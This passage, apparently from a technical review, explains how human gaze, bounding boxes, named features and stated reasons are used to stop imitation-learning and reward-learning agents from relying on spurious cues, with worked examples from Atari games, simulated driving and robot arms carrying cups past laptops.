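These scenes contained no artificial symbols. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) added some when it reused the recordings to test a method that replaces human gaze with maps from a vision-language model. Everyone who wrote GABRIL also worked on this paper. The symbols were a red circle imitating a brake light and arrows showing the previous steering and throttle. On the familiar routes, they misled GABRIL about as much as plain behavioural cloning, lowering GABRIL's score from 55.2 to 40.7 and behavioural cloning's from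 47.8 to 32.8. On new routes, behavioural cloning fell from 12.2 to 8.8 while GABRIL stayed at about 20. GABRIL scored higher in all four conditions. Each figure comes from only 20 drives, so the contrast between familiar and new routes could be chance.

Collecting gaze for every demonstration may not be necessary. For Seaquest and DemonAttack, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained agents on all the demonstrations but applied the gaze loss to only some of them. The agents still did reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data. A developer could therefore add gaze to part of an existing collection instead of recording everything again. But GABRIL had its largest gains under normal conditions in these two games, so less gaze data might not be enough in other games.

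### An agent that copies its last action

The symbol in the Atari test has a fixed place on the screen, so a gaze map can direct the network away from it. Usually nothing on the screen shows the previous action, but an agent that receives several recent frames can often infer that action from how the scene has moved. Researchers call an agent a copycat if it has learned to repeat its last action, and some call the problem inertia.

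*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the copycat problem arises when the expert's actions change rarely and the last action can be inferred from recent frames. Waiting at a red light meets both conditions. If two successive frames are the same, the car is standing still and the driver must have been braking. "Keep braking" is then the correct prediction in every frame except the one where the driver sets off. When the agent drives, its own braking keeps the frames the same, so it never sets off.

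The opposite error is more dangerous. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a car that is moving when a pedestrian appears. The copycat agent keeps going and brakes late or not at all, even though its error on the recorded demonstrations is low.

Past frames can help an agent by showing how fast things are moving, which a single image does not. But *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) cites six earlier studies in which policies given past observations did worse than policies given only the current one. Even when history helps, copying previous actions can still limit a policy's performance.

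Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that GABRIL does not address this problem, which the traffic light illustrates. The driver looks at the light, so the gaze map correctly marks it. But the light also grows in the image as the car approaches and stays the same size when the car stands still. Comparing the same few pixels across frames therefore reveals both the colour of the light and whether the driver was braking. A gaze map can't separate a cause from a confounder in the same place. The premise of steady gaze is also doubtful here, because what drivers have just done affects where they look next, as when someone who has begun to turn looks into the side road.

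Other remedies target information about the past directly. Wen and colleagues use adversarial training to make the policy ignore the previous action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system by Bansal and colleagues that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network has to use other cues. Hiding the past has a drawback, because a driver needs to know the car's speed to judge how hard to brake.

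## Teaching the agent to ignore what the trainer left unmarked

To stop an agent from depending on part of its input, a developer can change that part during training while keeping the right answer the same. Bansal and colleagues did this with their driving system by hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. If a trainer has marked the parts of an image that matter, software can change everything outside the marks and keep the right answer the same.

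The idea rests on a simple definition: a region is irrelevant to a decision if changing it leaves the decision as it was. Let $s$ be what the agent observes and $f(s)$ the same observation with only the unmarked parts altered. The agent should then satisfy

$$\pi(f(s)) = \pi(s),$$

a property called invariance. It resembles the definition of a robust policy from which Banayeeanzade and colleagues started, with the unmarked parts in place of the confounders. But their loss acts on the activation map, and a network can keep its responses to a brake light very faint and still brake by it. An invariance penalty compares outputs. If altering the light changes the decision, the penalty is positive, however faint the responses inside the network are.

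The method alters only the input, so it also works with networks that have no activation map. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that receives a list of objects instead of an image, where training could leave some objects out.

However, invariance alone does not make the agent use the marked parts. An agent that always brakes is perfectly invariant, so training needs another signal.

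### A judgement, some boxes and five blurs

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) combines invariance with evaluative feedback in a method called EXPAND. The agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$ and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After every fourth episode, the trainer watches a replay, judges actions as "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter for those actions.

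The judgements enter training through what Guan and colleagues call the advantage loss. If the trainer judged $a$ to be good, the loss is the amount by which the agent's favourite action beats it:

$$L_{\text{good}} = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

The loss penalises a bad action only while the agent values it above all other actions, and then pushes its value to at least 0.05 below that of the next best action.

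The boxes determine which parts of the image to blur. Let $M$ be 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and let $G(x)$ be a blurred copy of the frame $x$. The altered frame is

$$f(x) = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot G(x),$$

which keeps the boxes sharp and blurs the rest. (The equation printed in the paper has $M$ and $1-M$ swapped and would blur the boxes instead, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.) EXPAND makes five altered copies of each judged state, with blurs of different widths and strengths. Using twelve helped only slightly more.

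The copies have two uses. The trainer's judgement applies to each of them as well as to the original, so one judgement becomes six training examples. The copies also supply the invariance penalty, which is the average change in the action values over all $n$ copies and all $K$ possible actions:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert Q(f_i(s),a_k) - Q(s,a_k)\rvert.$$

Suppose the agent is playing Enduro, a car-racing game, and has three actions. The trainer has drawn boxes around the cars and lanes and judged the action "left" to be good.

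| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the original frame | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Value with the rest blurred | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Change | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The average change is 0.2, and EXPAND gives the penalty a weight of 0.1, so this copy adds 0.02 if it is the only copy. The advantage loss is zero on the original frame because the agent already prefers "left". On the blurred copy, the advantage loss is 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3, and it counts at full weight. The agent now prefers to go straight even though nothing inside the boxes changed, so it must have relied on something outside them, perhaps the mountains on the horizon.

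The penalty is stricter than the definition of invariance requires. If blurring raised all three values by 0.5, the agent would still go left, but the penalty would be 0.5.

Blurring also has a weakness, because the agent learns to ignore only the changes it sees in training. EXPAND's strongest blur averages over 11 by 11 pixels. This dims a 2 by 2 pixel light to about 4% of its brightness, but leaves the middle of an evenly coloured 20 by 20 pixel object unchanged. The agent could therefore keep using the colour of a large unmarked object with almost no penalty.

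### What the boxes saved

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pong, Asterix, Enduro, the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi has to deliver the right passenger. They simulated the human trainer, using fully trained agents to judge the actions and hand-written rules to mark the objects, such as the ball and both paddles in Pong.

In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play in 35% fewer game steps than earlier methods that learn from judgements. In Enduro, it passed a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER, one of those earlier methods, needed 120,000. The trainer gives feedback on a fixed schedule, so EXPAND saved a similar share of judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes gave no advantage over judgements alone.

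Blurring whole frames or cropping them at random did not help, and in some tasks it lowered the scores, so the gain does not come simply from training on more varied images. Guan and colleagues also tested each of the two uses of the blurred copies without the other. Either one alone clearly beat plain judgements, and the two together did best.

They then compared EXPAND with two other ways of using the same boxes. One was an adaptation of AGIL, in which a second network learns to predict the boxes and masks everything else. It helped only in Pong and hurt performance in the more complex games, possibly because the predictions failed in unfamiliar states.

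The other was an auxiliary attention loss, which trained the agent's attention map to match the boxes. With this loss, the agent learned no usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes may have conflicted with earning reward, and that deep reinforcement learning may be too unstable for such a loss. Unlike an imitating agent, whose targets stay fixed, a Q-network learns from targets that change with its own estimates.

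Their explanation is plausible, but the test does not rule out simpler ones. The weight of the attention loss, 0.1, came from earlier work on classifiers, and Pani and colleagues found in their robot experiments that a tenfold change in that weight removed the benefit. The attention loss also required a different network, with an extra module to produce the map. The result is therefore stronger evidence that attention losses are sensitive to such choices than that they cannot work in reinforcement learning.

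### Half an hour with three students

The human study was much smaller. Three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro, with at most 30 minutes of interaction per agent and three runs of each method. The students watched replays at a speed of their choice in a tool like a video player, and pressed one key for "good" and another for "bad". As in Uni-RLHF's later tool, software found and tracked the cars and lanes, so the students mostly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. They could also draw boxes by hand.

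In half an hour, trainers gave an average of 2,405 plain judgements, or 2,026 judgements with boxes, which is 16% fewer. EXPAND still learned significantly faster from the judgements with boxes.

Both totals amount to more than one judgement a second, so they probably include copies. The tool applied each judgement and its boxes to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout. With that assumption and the tracking software, the boxes take little effort to provide. Both work well in Enduro because its few kinds of object move smoothly along a road. The boxes could take much more effort in a cluttered kitchen, where a tracker loses objects behind a robot's arm.

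### Blurring each side in turn

EXPAND blurs only what the trainer left out, while the contrastive driving method of Biswas and colleagues also blurs what the driver looked at, in a separate copy. Let $x$ be the original image, $x^{+}$ the copy with a blur wherever the driver did not look, and $x^{-}$ the copy with a blur wherever the driver did. If $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, the loss is

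$$L = \max\bigl(\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^{+})\rVert - \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^{-})\rVert + \alpha,\ 0\bigr).$$

The loss reaches zero once blurring the places the driver looked at changes the features by at least $\alpha$ more than blurring the rest.

With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that ignores its input has two distances of zero and a loss of 1, so this loss, unlike EXPAND's penalty, discourages ignoring the input. But the loss falls to zero once blurring the gazed-at places moves the features by at least 1 more than blurring the background does. If the two distances are 4 and 3, the loss is zero although the agent still reacts strongly to the background. This may be one reason the method barely improved on behavioural cloning in the later Atari comparison, where a false cue only had to matter less than the rest of the screen. The method is also slower to train than GABRIL, because the encoder has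 to process three versions of each image.

Biswas and colleagues recorded about 70 minutes of driving by seven people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each gaze map covers the previous 15 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres. The system therefore stores each fixation as a point in the simulated world and projects it into the current view, so a fixation on a distant traffic light stays on the light as the car approaches.

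They used these recordings to retrain an existing driving network, in most cases mixed with about 600 minutes of driving by an automatic pilot. The table shows the average driving score out of 100 over 36 routes. It also shows how much the network's saliency map overlapped with human gaze, measured as the area highlighted by both divided by the area highlighted by either.

| Training | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
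|---|---|---|
| Original network | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Mixed recordings, no gaze loss | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Mixed recordings with gaze loss | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Human recordings, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Automatic pilot with simulated gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, since they differ only in the gaze loss. Adding the gaze loss raised the score by 1.8 points, although the car still drove badly. The network trained on the gaze loss alone matched human gaze best but could hardly drive. Part of that failure comes from retraining on so little data, because adding the ordinary driving loss to the same human recordings brought the score only to 4.82, below the original.

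The highest score came from simulated gaze, which a program generated by choosing objects in order of priority, starting with the vehicle ahead, then pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. The demonstrations in that test also came from the automatic pilot instead of people, so the gaze may not fully explain the difference.

Biswas and colleagues name several limits of their approach. Lighting affects the whole image, so no single region contains it. A car that a driver tracks only at the edge of their vision gets blurred, and training then teaches the network that the car matters less.

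### The forgotten fuel gauge

Invariance training treats everything outside the marks as irrelevant, including whatever the trainer forgot. Suppose an agent learns by imitation to play Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and refuels by passing over depots. The trainer marks the plane, the banks, the enemies and the depots, but forgets the fuel gauge at the bottom of the screen.

In 10% of the frames with a depot off to one side, the fuel gauge is low and the player turns towards the depot. In the other 90%, the tank is full and the player flies on. The frames are otherwise alike, so only the gauge shows which action is right.

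Once software blurs the fuel gauge beyond recognition, a low-fuel frame and a full-tank frame become the same image. A strictly invariant agent must act the same way in each original frame as in its blurred version, so it must treat the low-fuel and full-tank frames alike. The best it can do is turn towards the depot 10% of the time regardless of fuel. If it always takes the more likely action, it never refuels, so it crashes.

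A penalty is softer than a strict rule, and its effect depends on its weight $\mu$. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent turns when fuel is low, and let the penalty be $\mu$ times the average change in the probability of turning when the gauge is blurred. Most frames show a full tank, so the agent incurs the smallest penalty by treating a blurred gauge as full. Only the low-fuel frames then add to the total. If the agent never turns with a full tank, its total loss is

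$$-0.1\ln q + 0.1\,\mu q,$$

where the first term is the usual penalty for giving the demonstrated action a low probability. For $\mu$ between 1 and 9, the minimum is at $q = 1/\mu$. Above 9 the agent also starts to turn with a full tank, and at 10 the gauge no longer makes any difference.

| Weight of the penalty | Turns when fuel is low | Turns when the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 100% | 0% |
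| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 or more | 10% | 10% |

The same omission does much less harm under a weak attention loss. If the agent gives 5% of its attention to the unmarked gauge, the KL divergence rises by $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05. At a weight of 0.001, which worked best for robots, this adds 0.00005 to the total loss. Reading the gauge lowers the average action loss by 0.325, so the total loss is still lower when the agent reads it. Even with a larger weight, the network could keep a faint response to the gauge and amplify it, as it can with the brake light.

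An attention loss is loose enough that the agent can keep using an unmarked cue, whether the cue is false or is a true one that the trainer forgot to mark. A strong invariance penalty removes both kinds. A weak invariance penalty is a reasonable compromise because it discourages the agent from using an unmarked cue when the demonstrations can be explained without it, but still lets the agent use one that is needed to explain them.

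Reward gives agents trained by reinforcement learning a further safeguard. An EXPAND agent that ignored its fuel would crash and lose reward, which would counter the penalty. The main EXPAND experiments do not show how well this works, because the simulated trainer followed fixed rules and marked every object they covered.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what happens when the marks are wrong. A robot arm had to deliver a mug according to instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model read each instruction and marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. One version of the system set the unmarked numbers to zero, while the other added random noise to them and penalized any change this caused in the robot's estimate of how good its situation was.

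With perfect marks, both versions beat a system that received the instruction but no marks. With the language model's imperfect marks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft penalty kept its advantage. This fits the Riverraid example, since more demonstrations give more evidence that a wrongly excluded feature matters, but an agent can use that evidence only if it still receives the feature.

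The safety of ignoring everything outside a trainer's boxes therefore depends on how well the trainer knows the task. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that people know what their actions depend on, though people can overlook things they use. Teachers attach physical markers to relevant objects or name them, and training filters out the rest of the image. If a bowl always stands beside a cup in the demonstrations, marking the cup shows the robot which of the two to reach for. In a user study, robots learned the task better this way than from ordinary demonstrations that took the same amount of teaching time.

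### Naming what is irrelevant

A trainer can instead list what doesn't matter and leave everything else available to the agent. The agent can then use a fuel gauge that the trainer forgot to mention, but a brake light missing from the list can still mislead it.

*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) applies this to a robot that learns to handle objects with a human partner and later works with a second robot. The designers know that the human's clothes, skin and body shape will be absent then, so software outlines the person in every training image and recolours that area at random, blurs it, or fills it with newly generated content. This is meant to make the person's appearance an unreliable cue while keeping some signs of the interaction, such as how an object bends when the partner pulls on it.

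Biswas and colleagues point out that blurred images look unlike anything the agent will meet. Generated content also avoids this weakness. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) removes, restyles or replaces distracting objects in existing demonstrations, but a machine decides which objects are distracting. In *RoboAug* (2026), a person annotates the relevant region once, and software generates many scenes around it. In a bowl-stacking task with up to ten irrelevant objects on the table, the resulting policy beat the strongest competing method at every level of clutter.

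Naming the irrelevant feature is harder when the trainer is a user who does not know why the robot failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has only handled ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when it fetches a glass one. The user might mistakenly blame the coffee table. In a pilot study with a simulated robot arm, none of five participants identified the right features more often than chance.

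Their system therefore helps with the diagnosis. The user demonstrates the task once, and the system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one. It then shows the user the result. If the user says the material should not matter, the system makes copies of the demonstration with the same movements but other materials, and retrains the robot on them.

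In a study with 20 people, these comparisons made participants significantly better at identifying what had caused a failure, and their better answers made retraining more efficient. Participants also had to recognize when a feature did matter, for example when the task was to go to the blue object and the system proposed a red one. They did so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, retraining on their answers would have taught the agent to ignore a feature that the task required.

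## Pointing out the features that matter in a reward

People carrying a cup of coffee keep it upright and close to the table. Tilt and height matter in this task, but they are not objects that a trainer can look at or draw a box around in an image. A trainer can still name such features, and several methods use the names to learn a reward function. The robot then takes the path with the highest learned reward, including in scenes that the demonstrations did not cover.

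The reward is usually a weighted sum. Let $\phi_i(\tau)$ be the amount of feature $i$ along a path $\tau$, such as the distance from a laptop added up over all moments, and let $\theta_i$ be its weight. Then

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau).$$

A positive weight on the distance from the laptop favours paths that stay away from it, and a weight of zero means the distance doesn't matter. A designer or a language model supplies the list of features, and training finds the weights. Training can use demonstrations, by looking for weights that give the demonstrated paths high scores (inverse reinforcement learning), or comparisons, in which a person sees two paths and picks the better one.

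### Two distances that always change together

Suppose a laptop always stands right in front of a seated person, so that any path 10 cm farther from the laptop is also 10 cm farther from the person. The trainer steers the cup around both because coffee would ruin the laptop. Moving a path outwards by 10 cm changes its reward by 10 times the sum of the weights on the two distances, so training can determine only that sum. If the sum is 1, all the weightings in the table below fit the demonstrations equally well.

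Now someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table. Path A passes 60 cm from the laptop and 20 cm from the person, and path B does the reverse.

| Weight on laptop distance | Weight on person distance | Reward of A | Reward of B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 20 | A |
| ½ | ½ | 40 | 40 | either |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 60 | B |
| 2 | −1 | 100 | −20 | A |

The last weighting even rewards bringing hot coffee closer to the person. More demonstrations with the laptop in its old place would not rule out this weighting. But if the trainer says that only the laptop matters, the weight on the person must be 0, so the weight on the laptop must be 1.

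This is simple because "distance from the laptop" is already on the list. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which a network had to learn from images. Simulated trainers always preferred paths in which a robot arm handled the larger of two cubes over paths in which it handled the smaller one. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red. When the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model ranked the right path higher in only 17% of pairs, so it had mostly learned to favour red.

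Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents paths. This splits each path's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the preference, and a stricter version also pushes the two paths' remainders to be equal. The stricter version ranked 71% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four. Without reasons, the figures were 17% and 53%.

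The word "larger" probably did not achieve this alone, since nothing initially connects it to size in the image. The larger cube was blue in half of the training tasks, and the reason given was the same, so size was the feature that matched the reason across tasks. In a version that used measurements of the scene instead of images, accuracy was 78% when reasons were given for only a quarter of the comparisons, 82% when they were given for all of them, and 54% for an ordinary model given none.

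### Asking people for their reasons

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had already asked people which feature was most responsible for their preference. Their system learned driving styles from seven features, including speed and distance to other cars. It assumed that a person names feature $f$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(c\,\theta_f\,\lvert\phi_f(A)-\phi_f(B)\rvert\bigr),$$

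where a larger $c$ means more reliable answers. People should thus tend to name a feature that is important to them and differs a lot between the two paths. Ten participants answered 20 questions of this kind and 20 plain comparisons. In new traffic situations, they chose the driving learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. The method requires features that a user can understand, which the internal features of a neural network often are not.

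In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used what people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only its colour, the system assumes the other features didn't affect that choice. It can then create new comparisons by swapping the two mushrooms' weights or smells and keeping the same answer. If five unmentioned features differ, one answer becomes $2^5 = 32$ comparisons. In a study with 36 people, the full method, which also asked for preferences about individual features, learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone did, especially when few features mattered. Participants did not report significantly more frustration, though each group had only 12 people.

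Masked IRL, in which a language model marks the relevant numbers in a scene description, also treats what an instruction leaves out as irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues found that a system with the same instructions but no marks needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Vague instructions such as "Stay away" are harder, so a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person wanted to avoid. It found the right meaning 76% of the time.

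Clarifying vague instructions in this way raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%. But the share of relevant numbers that were marked fell from 91% to 88%, compared with 100% for clear instructions. Missing a relevant feature can do more harm than marking an irrelevant one, as the example of the forgotten fuel gauge shows.

### Indifference or inattention

Demonstrations can also leave a feature unsettled because the trainer was busy with something else. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at varying distances, even though they care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own attention level $\beta_i$. The probability of a demonstration is then

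$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr).$$

Only the product of attention and weight affects what the person does. A weight of 2 with an attention of 0.1 produces the same behaviour as a weight of 0.2 with an attention of 1. At zero attention, the demonstrations contain no information about the weight.

Comparisons have the same problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that choices alone generally aren't enough to separate how much people value a difference from how well they noticed it. If people choose each of two options about half the time, the options may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to see. Inattention also slows learning. The number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows as $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the level of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number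 of answers needed.

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always within two degrees of upright but passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 50 cm, the demonstrator was probably controlling the tilt and not the distance. Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators who optimized each feature and others who ignored it. A language model removes features that a typical person would not care about, such as the distance to an apple. The system then considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the observed variation.

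The test would miss the ambiguity in the laptop example. A trainer who keeps the cup at a steady distance from the laptop also keeps it at a steady distance from the person, so both features would look settled even though their weights are still unsettled. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each feature's variation as independent of the others, while real features are often correlated.

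### Naming the unsettled feature

Once the system has found a feature it is still uncertain about, the robot names that feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When learning from these, the system assumes the person paid close attention to the named feature and little to the rest. It assumes the opposite for the original demonstrations.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. They knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. In each task, the robot's existing data left the importance of one feature unclear, the distance to a person in one task and to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in each of three conditions. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale where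 the best and worst available paths differ by 1.

| What came before the demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot follow its current reward | −0.016 |
| An explanation naming the unsettled feature | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative, but only by about 4% of the scale. Most of that difference came from the assumptions about attention, which the system used only in the explanation condition. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the result by −0.017, about the same as demonstrations in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the assumptions to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation therefore helped mainly because it justified interpreting the demonstrations differently, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations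 themselves were better. However, with only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The explanation changed what people did. Most reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. With the explanation, they also controlled the other features less tightly. In the task about the person, distances to the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without feedback.

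However, people interpreted the request in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and passed closer to the object than they had in the other conditions, while others stayed as far away as possible. The average distance to the named object hardly changed. A feature's name evidently doesn't make clear whether the robot needs an example of the right distance or the right direction.

Participants did not find the task less demanding with an explanation, and they did not clearly prefer having one. Five chose the explanation, five chose watching the robot, and two chose no feedback. One participant who chose watching found it easier to make a small correction to an existing path.

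### Questions that direct attention

Requesting new demonstrations makes more work for someone who already had trouble demonstrating everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore use comparisons instead. Their system sorts the features into three groups and starts with a different assumption for each.

| Group | Example | Assumption before the first question |
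|---|---|---|
| Settled | Distance to the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations is reliable |
| Unsettled | Distance to the person | The weight could be anything, so the old estimate is discarded |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | The weight is close to zero |

The system then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Since nearly all the uncertainty is about the unsettled features, the two paths tend to differ in those features. In simulation, this gave rewards 13% better than the standard method did after five questions, averaged over 20 cases, and 11% better after ten.

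The robot can also ask the person to concentrate on the unsettled features. The model represents this with an attention level for each feature in each question. The probability that the person prefers path A to path B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,[\phi_i(A)-\phi_i(B)]\bigr)}.$$

Without an instruction, every $\beta_i$ has the same positive value. With one, the unsettled features keep that value and all others get zero.

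Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for the distance to the laptop and 0.8 for the distance to the person. Path A is 2 units farther from the laptop, and path B is 1 unit farther from the person. If the person attends equally to both distances, with $\beta = 1$, the sum is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and they choose A 60% of the time. If they attend only to the distance from the person, the sum is −0.8, and they choose A only 31% of the time. The person's true weights are the same in both cases, but a system that assumed full attention would wrongly take the second set of answers as evidence that the laptop matters less.

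Twelve people tested the method by comparing simulated paths, answering ten questions for each of two tasks. The new starting assumptions and the instruction each improved the learned reward significantly, and they reinforced each other. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. These participants reported much less physical effort than those in the earlier study, who had moved the arm by hand, but not significantly less workload overall. The researchers gave the system the correct grouping of features, so the study does not test whether it can find the grouping itself.

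In simulation, when the system mistakenly grouped a settled feature with the unsettled ones, it discarded a good estimate and did worse until new answers replaced that estimate. Mistakenly grouping an important feature with the irrelevant ones could be harder to undo, because the instruction sets the attention to that feature to zero, and later answers then can't change its weight directly.

Attention can also be too narrow. In simulations with one unsettled feature, the instruction helped over the first few questions, but performance then declined. The model requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If the weight on the person's distance grows to 0.9, no other weight can exceed $\sqrt{1-0.81}$, about 0.44. Answers about that distance alone don't show how to balance it against the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as features become settled,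 but have not yet tested this.

With the standard starting assumptions, the instruction eventually did worse in simulation than no instruction, but it helped real people. Ten questions may have been too few for the harm to appear. Simulated people also attend perfectly to every feature without help, which real people can't do.

### When the robot directs the person

Before the trainer acts, the robot tells them what to attend to, whereas an eye tracker records where they happen to look. If they follow the instruction, the system no longer has to infer their attention from their behaviour.

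The instruction may also influence the answer. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop should choose at random when asked to judge only the distance to it. But a request to focus on the laptop suggests that it matters, so the person may start to prefer paths that avoid it. Neither study could detect this, because participants knew in advance that all four features mattered. *Robots That Know What to Ask* proposes that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

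People may not fully follow the instruction. If they reject a path because the cup tips when the robot asked only about the distance to a person, the model attributes their choice to the distance. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. People who do follow the instruction may accept a path with an obvious fault that the robot didn't ask about.

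### When the important feature is not on the list

Measuring variation can't reveal a feature that the system doesn't measure. If its list of features includes the laptop, the table and the cup's tilt but not the distance to a sleeping cat, neither of the two 2026 methods can generate a question about the cat.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a person's physical corrections to detect features missing from the robot's reward. If someone pushes the robot's arm in a way that no listed feature explains, the robot asks them to teach it the missing one. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from right beside the cat to the far end of the table. A network learns the new feature from these movements, and the system adds it to the reward.

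In a later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot requests a new feature when its confidence that the existing ones explain the person's input falls below a threshold. But the existing features can explain a careless push just as poorly as a push away from the cat. This method treats an unexplained correction as a sign of an unknown feature, whereas the 2026 methods treat unexplained variation as inattention to a known one, and either interpretation can be wrong.

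Language is a more direct way to extend the list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop. A language model adds distance to the laptop as a feature and writes code to measure it. It then broadens the feature to cover other electronics and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer seems relevant. Broadening features matters because an earlier method that could only add them scored a perfect 1.00 in simulated navigation tasks when the list lacked a feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too specific.

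The user still has to notice the problem and mention it. If the robot carries the coffee over the laptop without spilling any, the user may say nothing, and the laptop stays off the list.

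## Where human attention and the needs of the task differ

When trainers name a feature, mark it or look at it, they show the agent what they attend to, which may differ from what the task requires. Guo and colleagues treat an expert's gaze as a "sufficient (but not necessary)" condition for a feature to be important, so a feature can matter even when no expert looks at it.

Rewarding an agent for attending where the expert looked relies only on those places being relevant to the task. Penalizing attention anywhere else, or blurring everything the expert didn't look at during training, also relies on nothing else being relevant. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend the kind of loss that Saran and colleagues wanted, which doesn't penalize an agent for attending to more places than people do.

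### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

Research on drivers tests both parts of the claim, and some of it supports the idea that people look at what matters. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, an on-road study of one driver, found very few fixations on the general scenery. The driver watched the road by default and looked away to specific, relevant targets.

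A driver can have a good reason to glance somewhere and still look at something irrelevant. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, describe a driver who is about to go straight over a crossroads and glances right to check for traffic. The driver's eyes land on the only thing there, a cyclist riding away from the junction. The cyclist doesn't affect the decision, which depends on the road being clear. Similarly, a driver glancing over the shoulder may look at the guardrail while checking for overtaking cars with peripheral vision. A gaze map would give its highest weight to the cyclist or the guardrail.

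Athletes choose such resting points deliberately. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022) describes a "visual pivot", a place from which the eyes can quickly reach any of several others, and a "gaze anchor", a place where the eyes stay while the player monitors everything else with peripheral vision.

People can also look at something important and fail to report it. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, had 45 people drive up to a junction in a simulator while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The simulation stopped as soon as a driver began to pull out in front of oncoming vehicles, and the researchers asked which vehicles had been there. Sixteen drivers failed to mention a motorcycle, and 11 of them had looked directly at it.

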